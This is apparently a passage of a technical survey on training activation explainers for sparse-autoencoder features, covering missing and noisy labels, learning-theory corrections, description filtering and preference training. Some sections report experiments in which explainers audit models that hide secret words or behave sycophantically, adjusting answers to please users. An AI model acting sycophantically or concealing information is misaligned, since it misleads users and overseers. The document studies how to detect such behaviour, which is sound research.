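### Other explanations for the blind spots

Fornasiere and colleagues build each explainer by further training the model that has the quirk, so the cause could be the starting weights rather than the answers. A model trained never to write "moon" may still avoid the word after it becomes an explainer. This explanation is less convincing for Italian food, since a model with that preference readily writes about it. But the explainer's own state may already contain the Italian-food component. The usual injection method adds the activation to that state, so adding more of that component may change little.

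It is unclear whether the starting weights contributed to the blind spot in Bersia and Gaintseva's study. The main text describes each explainer as a copy of the model under study, but the appendices describe additions to the base Qwen3-8B weights. If the appendices are right, the explainers didn't start from secret-keeping weights, and the blind spot must come from the activations and answers used in training. The layer experiment also suggests that the blind spot comes from the explainer's own training, because cancelling part of that training made the word more probable.

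Researchers could separate the two causes by training two explainers. One would start from ordinary weights and train on activations from a model with the quirk. The other would start from the quirky model's weights and train on ordinary activations. If only the first explainer had the blind spot, the omissions in the answers would be the likely cause.

These experiments are also an extreme case of missing labels. Each answer was correct for its question, since a question about a text's topic or tone can be answered without mentioning the secret word. The harm came from never asking about a concept that was always present. An SAE feature without a description is typically active on only about one activation in 800, and no experiment has tested whether omitting a feature that rare produces a similar blind spot.

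### Questions the activation cannot answer

In other training pairs, the answer is true but missing from the activation, as when the text explains only later why the court postponed a hearing. Cross-entropy training fits the probability of each answer $a$ given the activation $h$ and the question $q$. If $h$ says nothing about the answer, then

$$p(a \mid h, q) = p(a \mid q)$$

The right-hand side is the share of training examples in which question $q$ has answer $a$. At best, the explainer can reproduce the average mix of answers to that question, whatever the activation.

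Suppose 10% of the training answers say that a hearing was postponed for "procedural reasons", and the other 90% give 90 different specific reasons, each in 1% of the answers. Greedy decoding then always produces "procedural reasons". Sampling produces a specific reason nine times out of ten, and that reason is almost always wrong. The same training therefore leads to vague answers under greedy decoding and invented details under sampling. It doesn't teach the explainer to say that it can't tell, because no training answer says so.

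An activation often contains only part of the answer. If the explainer can detect only that a text is about probability, for example, its best guess is the average answer for texts on that topic. Its reply will then have the right topic but details from other texts.

In theory, these examples don't harm the explainer's answers to questions that can be answered from the activation, as long as the explainer can distinguish the two cases. If it can't, it has to blend them. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable examples, it would assign half of the probability to the correct answer and divide the other half among the average answers.

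The training data of Karvonen and colleagues probably contains many unanswerable questions. Half of its examples about system prompts provide activations from only one to three tokens near the end of the text, although the question may concern any detail of the prompt. A single activation also rarely determines the next 20 words, so the context-prediction examples teach the explainer to write one definite continuation when many are possible. Karvonen and colleagues note that their explainers often answer despite low confidence because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

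### Vague answers, invented details and nearby text

Explainers trained on this data give both vague and invented answers. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested released explainers mainly on Qwen3-32B while it reasoned through problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A language model judged 49.4% of 77 answers to be generic. When the researchers asked what the model being explained was uncertain about, a frequent answer was its calculations, which would fit almost any of the problems.

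The specific answers often had the right topic and the wrong details. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the explainer wrote that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", a common textbook exercise. For a problem about ice cubes melting in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. The average-answer argument predicts such errors when an activation shows only that the text is a counting problem.

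In another test, the explainer had to predict the result of a sum before the model wrote it. It repeatedly gave "10" and "12", even when the true answers were 909 and -8,369. Jakkli and colleagues caution that the right number may have been among its less probable answers, which they didn't check.

They also gave the model puzzles with an essential fact missing and compared its activations with those on the same words in the complete versions. The explainer's outputs mentioned missing information for 59% of the complete puzzles and 57% of the incomplete ones. They did not name the missing fact in any of the 54 cases.

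Some correct answers may come from reconstructing the text near the activation. Jakkli and colleagues edited the reasoning that led up to a point where the model changed direction, but left the words at that point unchanged. The explainer correctly updated its explanation of why the direction changed in 8 of 15 cases, and all eight answers repeated a keyword from just before that point.

This behaviour can arise even when the training answers are correct. Most of the standard training is predicting nearby text, and most of the other questions can also be answered from the text. An explainer that reconstructs the text and answers from it could reach as low a loss as one that reads something deeper in the activation, so the training data can't favour the deeper reading.

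Explainers can also give stock answers when the information is present. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four explainers on models hiding one of 20 secret words. Nearly all wrong answers named none of the 20 words. The explainers wrote "secret" or "password" instead, often repeating a word from the question. When the explainers scored only the 20 candidates, accuracy on Qwen3-8B rose from 41% to 65%. When the free-form answer had named no candidate, this method found the right word in 32% to 48% of cases, depending on the explainer, compared with 5% for guessing.

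An explainer can thus have useful evidence about the answer and still write a stock phrase, because the phrase is more probable than any specific answer. One way to detect this is to ask the same question without any activation, which shows the explainer's average answer. The workshop version of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al.) recommends this as a standard check. If adding the activation changes the probabilities of the candidate answers but not the written answer, the activation contains information that the written answer doesn't show.

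### Replacing the questions

If unanswerable questions cause vague and invented answers, replacing those questions should improve the answers. Bauer and colleagues tested their replacement for the LatentQA questions with the rest of the recipe unchanged. On their benchmark of 11 kinds of tasks, where 0 is chance, the average score over three training runs rose from 0.244 to 0.310. This was the largest single gain among their changes, which together raised the score to 0.435.

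The swap changed more than whether the questions could be answered. A newer language model wrote the new questions, and they are about the reasoning of the model being explained, as are several of the benchmark's tasks. Bauer and colleagues separately kept the LatentQA questions and replaced only the web text used for context prediction with that model's own reasoning. This raised the score from 0.244 to 0.274, which suggests that the source of the text could account for part of the larger gain.

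Answers became more specific, but invention at first got worse. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the new data encouraging specific claims, which are easier to recognise as false than vague ones. It could also mean that many of the new questions are still unanswerable, since they report no check that the activations contain the answers. A cleaner test would keep the same questions and topics and vary only the share whose answers a probe can recover from the activations.

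### Yes/no answers that rank well but default to "No"

Bauer and colleagues also tested whether explainers could detect sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user. An explainer trained with the original recipe had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. But its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.83. It usually gave "Yes" a higher probability for sycophantic answers than for other answers, but the probability was seldom high enough for it to output "Yes".

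Missing positives in the training labels would produce this pattern, since they preserve the ranking but make a threshold of one half too high.

The yes/no training data makes this an unlikely main cause, because "Yes" and "No" are about equally common in it. Some of the "No" answers may be wrong, since a label swapped in at random can be true by chance. For example, the question may ask whether a text mentions Paris, with "No" as the target, although the text mentions both London and Paris. Let $f$ be the share of "No" answers that should be "Yes", and assume that every recorded "Yes" is right. The selection rate of a true "Yes" is then

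$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5f} = \frac{1}{1+f}$$

The selection rate can't fall below one half, even if every "No" is wrong. Missing positives alone therefore can't make an explainer answer "No" when the truth is certainly "Yes", but they could affect doubtful cases. If 20% of the "No" answers were wrong, the selection rate would be 0.83, and the explainer would answer "Yes" only when the true probability of "Yes" was above 0.6.

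A simpler explanation is that the explainer leans towards "No" on unfamiliar questions. Sycophancy isn't among the seven training tasks, and a constant shift towards "No" would lower accuracy without changing the ranking. Bauer and colleagues report this tendency in explainers based on Qwen models. Karvonen and colleagues trained explainers based on Gemma and Llama on the same data, so testing those would help. If the labels were the cause, these explainers should have the same tendency.

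Bauer and colleagues also use the explainer's default to "No" to explain why Jakkli and colleagues found that it could barely detect sycophancy. But Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC of at most 0.60. If they calculated it from the explainer's probabilities rather than its yes/no answers, a default to "No" can't explain the low score.

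## Corrections from learning theory and what each would need

If an explainer ranks answers well but answers "No" too often, its user can lower the threshold for "Yes" without retraining it. Defects in feature descriptions, however, usually require changes to training. Researchers have developed such changes for missing, ambiguous and wrong labels, mostly for classifiers that choose from a fixed list. Whether they work for explainers depends on what the developer knows about the labels. Under one-of-many sampling, the developer knows which described features each target leaves out, but not which descriptions are wrong.

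### Training on the whole active set

In most datasets with missing labels, nobody knows how many are missing. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022) calculate in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* that, at one second per category, a person would need almost six days to check a single Wikipedia article against all of the roughly 500,000 categories. An SAE evaluates every feature for each activation, which gives the active set and its size $k$, so the selection rates under a uniform draw are known. If only 18 of 80 active features have descriptions, $k$ should be 18 in the formulas below.

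The simplest correction is to stop sampling and train on every description in the active set $S$:

$$L_{\text{all}}(h) = -\sum_{i \in S} \log p(y_i \mid h)$$

The explainer still writes one description at a time, but each activation now has $k$ targets. With 80 descriptions of eight tokens each, an activation has 640 target tokens instead of eight. Keeping the random draw and multiplying its loss by $k$ takes less compute. The average loss is the same, because the weight cancels the $1/k$ chance of drawing each feature, but the training signal is noisier.

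Either version repairs the crowded-set example, in which the active set is $\{a, b, c\}$ with probability 0.6 and $\{d\}$ with probability 0.4:

| Feature | Share of targets under a uniform draw | Weight $k$ | Weighted share | Explainer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (likewise $b$ and $c$) | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| $d$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

Feature $a$ now ranks above $d$, which is the right order for precision. A developer could also train a small predictor of the active set's expected size, which is 2.2 here, and multiply the scores by that size to recover the plain probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4.

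The weights reduce the effective sample size when active sets vary in size. If half of the activations have 40 active features and half have 120, the second half gets three-quarters of the total weight, and the weighted sample is equivalent to an unweighted sample 80% as large.

Neither version increases the number of features described in a single output. To do that, the training target could be a list of descriptions in random order. After $j$ items, the next one is equally likely to be any of the remaining $k-j$, so a well-trained explainer would not repeat descriptions within a list. A complete list would cover all 50 features in one output, whereas single descriptions take 225 outputs on average. Five lists of ten would cover 67% of the set, slightly more than the 64% from 50 single descriptions, because the lists can still overlap.

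Exact collisions are also easy to remove at this stage. If five of 50 features share the description "places and locations", the developer can draw from the 46 distinct descriptions instead of the 50 features, which lowers the shared phrase's probability from 10% to 2.2%. This doesn't help with near-duplicates, which word the same meaning differently.

### Weighting by the inverse of the selection rate

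Weighting by $k$ is a special case of a more general correction from Jain, Prabhu and Varma (2016), in *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions for Recommendation, Tagging, Ranking & Other Missing Label Applications*. If $\ell_i$ is the loss for label $i$ and $e_i$ its selection rate, the corrected loss is

$$L = \sum_{i \text{ named}} \frac{\ell_i}{e_i}$$

The corrected loss provably equals, on average, the loss on complete labels. Labels may go missing together or at different rates, as long as each label's chance of being recorded is known and above zero.

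This lets a developer draw strong features more often without biasing the explainer towards them. At "hearing", where the strengths add up to 11, the weight would be $11/5 = 2.2$ for feature A and 11 for feature D. But the theorem also assumes that every label present is correct, and D's description, which gets the largest weight, is wrong. Wrong descriptions could often get large weights, because descriptions may fit weak activations less well.

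Menon and colleagues showed that a uniform draw needs no weights for recall. Jain and colleagues prove a related result for missing labels and note that $k$ is sometimes available even when the labels aren't. For instance, a face detector can count the people in a photograph without naming them. A developer should therefore leave the draws unweighted for coverage and weight them by $k$ for precision.

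Most uses of these weights have relied on guessed rates. Jain and colleagues proposed a formula that predicts a label's rate from how often it occurs, and fitted it to data from Wikipedia and Amazon. Later researchers applied the average of the two fits to unrelated datasets. Schultheis and colleagues show that the resulting precision estimates can exceed 300%. They recommend testing on data that has no missing labels or whose bias the researchers control. For explainers, the first option would require test activations labeled with their complete active sets.

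### When only the finished pairs are available

Someone who has the training pairs but not the SAE can't look up which features are active for each activation. They could treat each feature as a separate yes/no problem, count activations whose targets don't name it as unlabelled, and apply the inverse-rate weights for positive and unlabelled data. Schultheis and Babbar (2021) study the resulting cross-entropy in *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels*. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a feature is active and its selection rate $e$ is 1/80, a target that names it contributes $-80\log p + 79\log(1-p)$. The second term falls without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so a flexible model can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain about the few named examples. Schultheis and Babbar prove that no other unbiased loss avoids this, and that for small rates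 the variance grows in proportion to $1/e$. In their experiments, the unbiased losses overfitted more, and the uncorrected loss did better on recall-type measures.

Kiryo and colleagues, in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), propose a remedy. If $\pi$ is the share of activations in which the feature is active, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the losses when it is active and inactive, their loss is

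$$\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{named}}[\ell_1] + \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{named}}[\ell_0]\Big)$$

The difference in brackets estimates the loss on activations without the feature. The true loss can't be negative, so the method replaces negative estimates with zero. This makes the estimate slightly biased, but Kiryo and colleagues prove an error bound of the same order as the unbiased version's.

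For each feature, the method needs $\pi$ and named examples that are typical of all activations containing that feature. Uniform draws break the second condition when active sets differ in size. Most features are also very rare, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the method to such imbalance and to unlabelled positives that closely resemble negatives. According to *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020), these losses penalise negatives too little.

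A developer who has the SAE can compute $\pi$ by counting but has no use for it, since the SAE already shows whether each feature is active. Someone who receives only the finished pairs needs $\pi$ and would have to guess it for tens of thousands of features.

### What classifiers lose with one label per image

Cole and colleagues measured how much performance drops when each training input has only one label. They took four fully labelled image datasets and kept one correct label, chosen at random, for each training image. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images for each label. A perfect score is 100.

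| Dataset | Possible labels | Full labels | One label, others treated as absent | Best method with one label | One label and all true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 20 | 89.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 87.1 |
| COCO | 80 | 75.8 | 64.1 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| NUS | 81 | 52.6 | 42.0 | 51.0 | 46.9 |
| CUB | 312 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |

These scores are from 2021 and an older kind of network, so the differences between columns matter more than the absolute values. The best method recovered between 44% and 85% of the loss on the first three datasets, but only 9% on CUB.

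CUB is the closest of the four to an SAE's active sets because its images have more than 30 correct labels each, over ten times as many as the others. Telling the model about every true negative removes all the false negatives but recovers only 2.2 of the 13 points lost (last column). Most of the loss on CUB therefore comes from seeing one positive label per image instead of more than 30, and changing the penalty on the other labels can't make up for the missing positives.

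The methods themselves also ranked differently on crowded images. The most elaborate one estimates the missing labels during training and did best on VOC and NUS, but on CUB it was among the worst. Two simpler methods did best there. One divides the penalty on unnamed labels by their number. The other doesn't penalise individual unnamed labels at all, but adds the term

$$\left(\frac{\hat{k} - k}{L}\right)^2$$

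where $L$ is the number of possible labels, $k$ the true average number per image and $\hat{k}$ the number the model predicts. Cole and colleagues had to take $k$ from the full labels. An SAE would supply it for each activation.

They also drew each image's label once and reused it throughout training, whereas an explainer's developer can draw again on every pass. Ten passes would cover about 12% of an active set of 80, while training on every description would cover all of it.

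Verelst, Rubenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations*, average the model's predictions over training to identify labels that are probably missing, then stop penalising those labels. On COCO, their method scored 72.1, compared with 66.9 for treating unnamed labels as absent and 79.3 for training on full labels. In a related comparison on validation images, the method scored 72.0, but training on the same guesses as if they were correct labels scored only 64.1, so the guesses were good enough to withhold a penalty but not to replace labels.

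That distinction could help with descriptions that a filter removed. Let $W$ be the removed descriptions of features active in $h$, and $p(W \mid h)$ the total probability that the explainer gives them. The developer could train with

$$-\log \frac{p(y \mid h)}{1 - p(W \mid h)}$$

which no longer pushes the probability of those descriptions towards zero. It doesn't teach the explainer to write them either, and it can't protect a feature that never had a description.

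Xu, Qiao and colleagues (2022), in *One Positive Label is Sufficient*, derive a loss for single labels that is meant to match the full-label loss on average:

$$\frac{1}{d_\gamma L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[d_j\,\ell_1^{\,j} + (1-d_j)\,\ell_0^{\,j}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the named label and $d_j$ is the probability that label $j$ is correct. The title is somewhat misleading, because the formula requires $d_j$ for every label, and the method estimates these probabilities partly from similar examples. An SAE removes the need to estimate them, since $d_j$ is 1 for active features and 0 for the rest. Substituting these values gives yes/no training on complete labels.

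### Matching descriptions to directions

The simplest partial-label method averages the loss over the candidate labels. As Wen and colleagues point out, the wrong candidates can then seriously distort the predictions. Iterative disambiguation instead weights each candidate in the set $s$ by how probable the model currently finds it:

$$w_y = \frac{p(y \mid v)}{\sum_{y' \in s} p(y' \mid v)}$$

It trains on these weights, recalculates them and repeats. A harsher version trains only on the candidate with the lowest loss.

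Both versions favour descriptions that are easy to predict. Suppose the right description of a direction is "French cities" and appears in every candidate set, while "places and locations" appears in 90% of them. Because the broad phrase is common in training, the explainer starts out finding it 200 times as probable. If we ignore the other candidates and let the explainer fit the weights fully in each round, the two versions develop as follows:

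| Round | Probability of "French cities", weighted version | Lowest-loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 10% |

The weighted version slowly recovers because the sets without the broad phrase increase the right description's share every round. The lowest-loss version never improves because it picks the broad phrase whenever it is available. If the broad phrase were in every set, the weighted version would also get stuck, at 200 to 1. Wen and colleagues describe how methods that try to identify the true label have the same weakness when a wrong label regularly occurs with it.

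A developer who has the dictionary can avoid the problem by using single-direction pairs alongside the full activations, because each pair matches a description to its direction.

Disambiguation would still be useful if the labelling model proposed several descriptions for each feature and the developer kept them all. The developer could then use training to choose between "newspaper prose" and "names of months" for feature D. The right description would have to be among the proposals. The developer should also use the weighted version, with starting weights that don't depend on how common each phrase is.

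### Forward and backward correction

For wrong labels, Patrini and colleagues, in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), propose two corrections based on the transition matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that the labelling model writes $j$ when $i$ is right. Forward correction applies the errors to the explainer's predictions before comparing them with the written label $j$. Backward correction changes the loss with the inverse matrix:

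$$\ell_{\text{forward}} = -\log \sum_i T_{ij}\,p(i \mid v), \qquad \ell_{\text{backward}} = -\sum_i (T^{-1})_{ji}\,\log p(i \mid v)$$

If the labelling model writes "places and locations" for 60% of French-city features, and an explainer treats a group of these features alike, ordinary training leads the explainer to write the broad phrase 60% of the time. With forward correction, the explainer's loss is lowest when it gives "French cities" a probability of 1, because the matrix then predicts the observed split of 40% "French cities" and 60% "places and locations". Greedy decoding therefore produces "French cities" instead of the broad phrase, even though most of the training labels are still wrong.

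Backward correction has the same average effect, but for each label written as "French cities" it uses 2.5 times the loss for that phrase minus 1.5 times the loss for "places and locations". The explainer can lower this combined loss without limit by pushing the probability of the broad phrase towards zero. Patrini and colleagues note that these coefficients can differ by orders of magnitude, which makes learning harder. They found that forward correction often performed better.

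Forward correction helps only if the explainer generalises across features. An explainer flexible enough to treat every direction separately sees one label for each. If that label is "places and locations", the forward loss is

$$-\log(0.6\,p_{\text{French}} + p_{\text{places}} + \dots)$$

and it is lowest when the explainer simply repeats the label. The correction therefore needs a constrained explainer, such as a small adapter, or features with many close neighbours.

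It also needs the matrix $T$. On images, the corrected networks came within a few points of training on clean labels, where noise could reduce the accuracy of ordinary training by 40% or more. But on a dataset with 100 classes, 500 images per class and heavy noise, estimating $T$ removed most of the gain. Feature dictionaries have far fewer examples of each description, and free text has no fixed list of classes. Patrini and colleagues also left open how to handle errors that depend on the individual input, as a labelling model's errors do.

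### A matrix over clusters of descriptions

Grouping the descriptions into clusters could make the matrix manageable, but the clusters would have to separate broad descriptions from specific ones. If "French cities" and "places and locations" were both in a geography cluster, the matrix would count the broad label as correct for a French cities feature. With separate clusters for specific and broad place descriptions, the matrix could record how often one is mislabeled as the other. The correction could then make a specific place description more likely, although the explainer would still have to infer which one from other features or its own knowledge.

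Estimating such a matrix requires a sample of features with checked descriptions. To measure a 60% error rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, a developer needs about 92 features per row, or about 1,840 for twenty clusters. In the Gemma SAE that Meng and colleagues audited, only 22.5% of features had a coherent pattern, so the developer would have to inspect about 8,200 features to find 1,840 that did. Two hundred clusters would require ten times as many.

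The checked descriptions might be more useful as training data. Meng and colleagues got most of their gain with 1,500 descriptions, so 1,840 correct ones could train a reasonable explainer without any matrix. An experiment would have to show that using the matrix improves on training with the checked descriptions alone.

In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the need for checking. They estimate $T$ from examples whose labels match the models' predictions, since those labels are probably correct. They then train a noise-aware model and gradually blend its predictions into the labels. On six image and text datasets, mostly with errors from automatic labelling tools, this removed about a quarter of the errors on average. But a model that has learned to write "places and locations" will agree with that label even when the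 label is wrong. The method would then count those features as clean and underestimate the error that matters most.

In *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026) replace the matrix with a small network that takes the noisy label and the model's internal representation of the input, and outputs a corrected label, so the correction can vary with the input. They train it on 5,000 checked images out of 50,000, and also test it with 1,000. Since their checked images have no noisy labels, they use a second classifier to simulate them. Someone auditing Neuronpedia wouldn't need this step, because they would have both the original description and the corrected one. For free text, the small network would have to be a language model that edits descriptions, and nobody seems to have tested that on SAE features.

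### Correcting one word at a time

An explainer's loss is a sum over the tokens of the description, so a correction could also work at the level of tokens. Hiranandani and colleagues write forward correction for next-token prediction, but in practice they use something simpler. They freeze the original language model and train a second, smaller one on a small amount of data from the target task. At each step, they multiply the two models' probabilities for every token and rescale:

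$$p_t = \frac{b_t \odot r_t}{\|b_t \odot r_t\|_1}$$

where $b_t$ comes from the frozen model and $r_t$ from the smaller one.

For an explainer, the frozen model would be trained on the ordinary descriptions and the smaller model on checked ones. Suppose the explainer gives "places" a probability of 0.6 and "French" 0.4 as the first word, and the smaller model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The combined probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. For a feature that responds to places in general, the explainer might give "places" 0.95 and "French" 0.01, and "places" would still be much more likely after combining.

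This correction suits an error that affects thousands of features in the same way, and it doesn't need clusters or an explicit matrix. The smaller model should receive the feature's direction as well as the text so far, because otherwise it can learn only a general preference for certain words. It also can do little to recover a correct description if the original explainer gives that description almost no probability.

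Hiranandani and colleagues report that their method outperformed the baselines with three language models on four text-generation datasets. In those experiments, however, the "noise" was the difference between general and task-specific text, so the results don't show how well the method removes factual errors.

### Robust losses and low-loss examples

Robust losses need no matrix and no checked sample. They limit how strongly an example can influence training when the model finds its label improbable. A common one, generalised cross-entropy, is

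$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the written label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0 it becomes ordinary cross-entropy. It is designed for inputs with one right label, where an improbable label is probably wrong.

Under one-of-many sampling, each right description has a low probability. If a description makes up a share $w_i$ of the targets, the best prediction under this loss is proportional to $w_i^{1/(1-q)}$ instead of $w_i$. In the example where "places and locations" has a share of 0.10 and 45 other descriptions have 0.02 each, setting $q = 0.7$ would raise the probability of the shared phrase to 83%, so a loss meant to protect against errors would make the explainer write the vaguest description most of the time.

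*Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) points out that models trained with many robust losses still overfit, and proposes a lower limit on the training loss, which suits one-of-many sampling better. Noisy labels imply a minimum loss that a model can't beat without memorising, so training should not reward it for going lower. This minimum is usually unknown, but here the developer can calculate it from the active set. It is $\log k$ for $k$ distinct descriptions. The limit guards against memorising which description was paired with which activation, but not against wrong descriptions. With single-direction pairs, each input has one fixed label, so the observed labels imply no such minimum.

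Another family of methods discards examples with a high loss, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to predict than right ones. In feature dictionaries the reverse can be true, because a broad wrong description may be one of the most common phrases in the data. Take an invented set of 1,000 descriptions:

| Descriptions | Number | Loss | After discarding the 300 with the highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
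| Right and common | 600 | low | 600 |
| Right but rare | 150 | high | 0 |
| Wrong and unusual | 150 | high | 0 |
| Wrong and broad | 100 | low | 100 |

The share of wrong descriptions falls from 25% to 14%, but the explainer loses every rare concept and keeps every overly broad label, and the remaining errors are consistent with one another. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these two kinds of example, clean but hard ones and noisy but easy ones, can lead a model to reinforce its own mistakes.

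With full activations, the loss also depends on the size of the active set, $k$. Even a perfectly trained explainer has a loss of 5.7 when $k$ is 300 and 3.0 when $k$ is 20. Discarding high-loss examples would therefore remove activations with large active sets, whether or not their descriptions were right. Subtracting $\log k$ from the loss first would avoid this, but rare descriptions could still be discarded.

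### Replacing labels with the explainer's own answers

Yang and colleagues replace doubtful labels during training instead of discarding them. Their language model answers each mathematics problem several times. Its most common answer replaces the reference answer if that answer's share is rising over the course of training and it matches the most common answer from earlier rounds. When the reference answers for half the problems were unlikely wrong answers, this method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9. When a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, the gain was only 0.4 points.

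This is some of the strongest recent evidence that a language model can correct its own noisy labels, but the method is harder to apply to explainers. Descriptions are harder to compare than mathematical answers, so a developer would have to group them by meaning before counting votes. On full activations, a correct explainer should name different features in different samples, and a vote would suppress these correct answers. The method therefore suits only single directions.

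The method also relies on the right answer becoming more probable during training. The theorem of Yang and colleagues assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. This may be true for feature D if the explainer already associates its direction with news reports and only one label is about months. It is less likely when training on thousands of labels has made the explainer favor broad phrases. "Places and locations" could then be the most common answer and also become more probable during training, so the method would replace correct specific labels with it. Reference labels that the developer has checked should therefore stay fixed.

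### Which corrections carry over

The verdicts below follow from the conditions and calculations above, since no published experiment has applied these corrections to explainers trained by one-of-many sampling.

| Correction | What it requires | Do feature descriptions meet this? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all active descriptions | The active set and a description for each feature | Yes, except for features without a usable description | Best option for missing labels |
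| Weight each draw by $k$ | The number of described active features | Yes | Use for precision, not for coverage |
| Inverse selection-rate weights | Known rates above zero and correct labels | The rates are known, but some labels are wrong | Useful for uneven draws, but can amplify wrong descriptions |
| Non-negative positive-unlabelled loss | How often each feature is active | Only if the developer has the SAE | Unnecessary with the SAE, impractical without it |
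| Estimating missing labels during training | Few correct labels per input | No, active sets are large | Read the labels from the SAE instead |
| Iterative disambiguation | The right description among the candidates, and no wrong one that is always there too | Sometimes | Add single-direction pairs, and keep this for choosing between proposed descriptions |
| Forward correction | The transition matrix and an explainer that generalises across features | Not for free text, possibly for clusters | Worth testing against direct training on the checked sample |
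| Backward correction | The same matrix, with a stable inverse | No | Avoid |
| Token-level reweighting | A sample of checked descriptions | Not yet, but a developer could collect one | Promising for errors shared by many features |
| Robust losses | One right label per input and scattered errors | Not with one-of-many sampling | Avoid on full activations |
| Keeping only low-loss examples | Wrong labels that are harder to predict than right ones | No, broad errors are easy to predict | Avoid |
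| Replacing labels by majority vote | A right answer that is more probable than the wrong one | Probably for scattered errors, not for shared ones | Worth testing on single directions |

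## Corrections already tried on activation explainers

Interpretability researchers have tried discarding doubtful descriptions before training and rewarding an explainer for text that passes a test on the network itself. Another method doesn't change training but discards answers that the explainer doesn't repeat. None of these remedies needs a transition matrix or selection rates.

### Filtering descriptions before training

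Meng and colleagues filter Neuronpedia's descriptions in two stages, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as the judge. For each feature, the judge receives the description and up to 12 activating passages, each extending 18 tokens on either side of its most strongly activating token. It scores from 1 to 5 how consistently the strongest tokens play the same role and how specific the description is, and it identifies which passages the description fits.

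| Stage | Passages | Minimum for both scores | Minimum share of passages that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | up to 12 | 3 | 75% |
| Second, for training | up to 8 | 4 | 87.5% |
| Second, for the strictest test sets | up to 8 | 5 | 87.5% |

These thresholds still let in descriptions that are slightly too general. The judge's instructions define a specificity score of 4 as a clear explanation "with minor overbreadth", and a 4 meets the threshold for training. The judge also reads only passages that activate the feature, so it has no evidence of how many other passages the description would fit.

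Meng and colleagues then trained explainers for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B on between 1,500 and 48,000 filtered pairs. The same Qwen model judged how often the outputs agreed with Neuronpedia's descriptions of held-out features:

| Training pairs | Test descriptions that meet the training standard | Test descriptions that meet the stricter standard | Stricter standard, low-numbered features only |
|---|---|---|---|
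| 0 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 3,000 | 38.4% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| 6,000 | 41.8% | 44.2% | 76.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 24,000 | 51.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Increasing the number of pairs from 12,000 to 48,000 adds four to seven points on the first two test sets. Each figure comes from a single training run, with a sampling error of about 1.6 points on those sets. Low-numbered features need far fewer examples.

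The table can't show whether filtering helped, because Meng and colleagues trained no explainer on unfiltered pairs. The test descriptions passed the same filter as the training pairs, and the judge counts broader versions of a description as agreement. A better test would be to train one explainer on 12,000 filtered pairs and another on 12,000 unfiltered pairs, then measure how often text written from their outputs activates the features.

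Based on noise theory, the filter should help modestly. It should catch descriptions that plainly don't fit their passages, but a robust explainer can already correct some of those if the neighbouring labels are right. Many slightly broad descriptions will pass the filter because they are the most likely to agree with each other.

The filter also leaves most features without a description. For layer 31, where the manual audit found accurate descriptions for only 11.5% of features, Meng and colleagues had enough pairs for a training set of 12,000 but not for one of 24,000. Even counting the 2,200 pairs they reserved for testing, at most a tenth of the dictionary's 262,000 features passed the filter. If those features were active as often as the others, at most about eight features in an active set of 80 would have descriptions that could be used in a training target.

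This excludes features with several meanings, and probably most features whose meaning depends on text more than 18 tokens back or lies only in their effect on the output.

### Rewarding descriptions that activate the feature

He et al. train the explainer on unfiltered labels and correct it afterwards. The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions of 10,000 to 40,000 features, depending on the model and layer. It then writes six descriptions for each of 5,000 or 10,000 other features. A separate language model writes four texts from each description, and the researchers run these texts through the network. The description's score is the feature's highest activation anywhere in the four texts.

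The scores determine which two descriptions form a training pair. The highest-scoring description is preferred, and the rejected one is the best of those that score at least 15% lower. If six descriptions of a French-city feature score 10, 9, 8, 4, 0 and 0, the 10 is preferred and the 8 is rejected. Rejecting the 8 instead of a 0 forces the explainer to learn a finer distinction.

Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred text $y_w$ relative to the rejected text $y_l$. For a feature direction $v$, the loss is

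$$-\log s\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid v)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid v)}\right)$$

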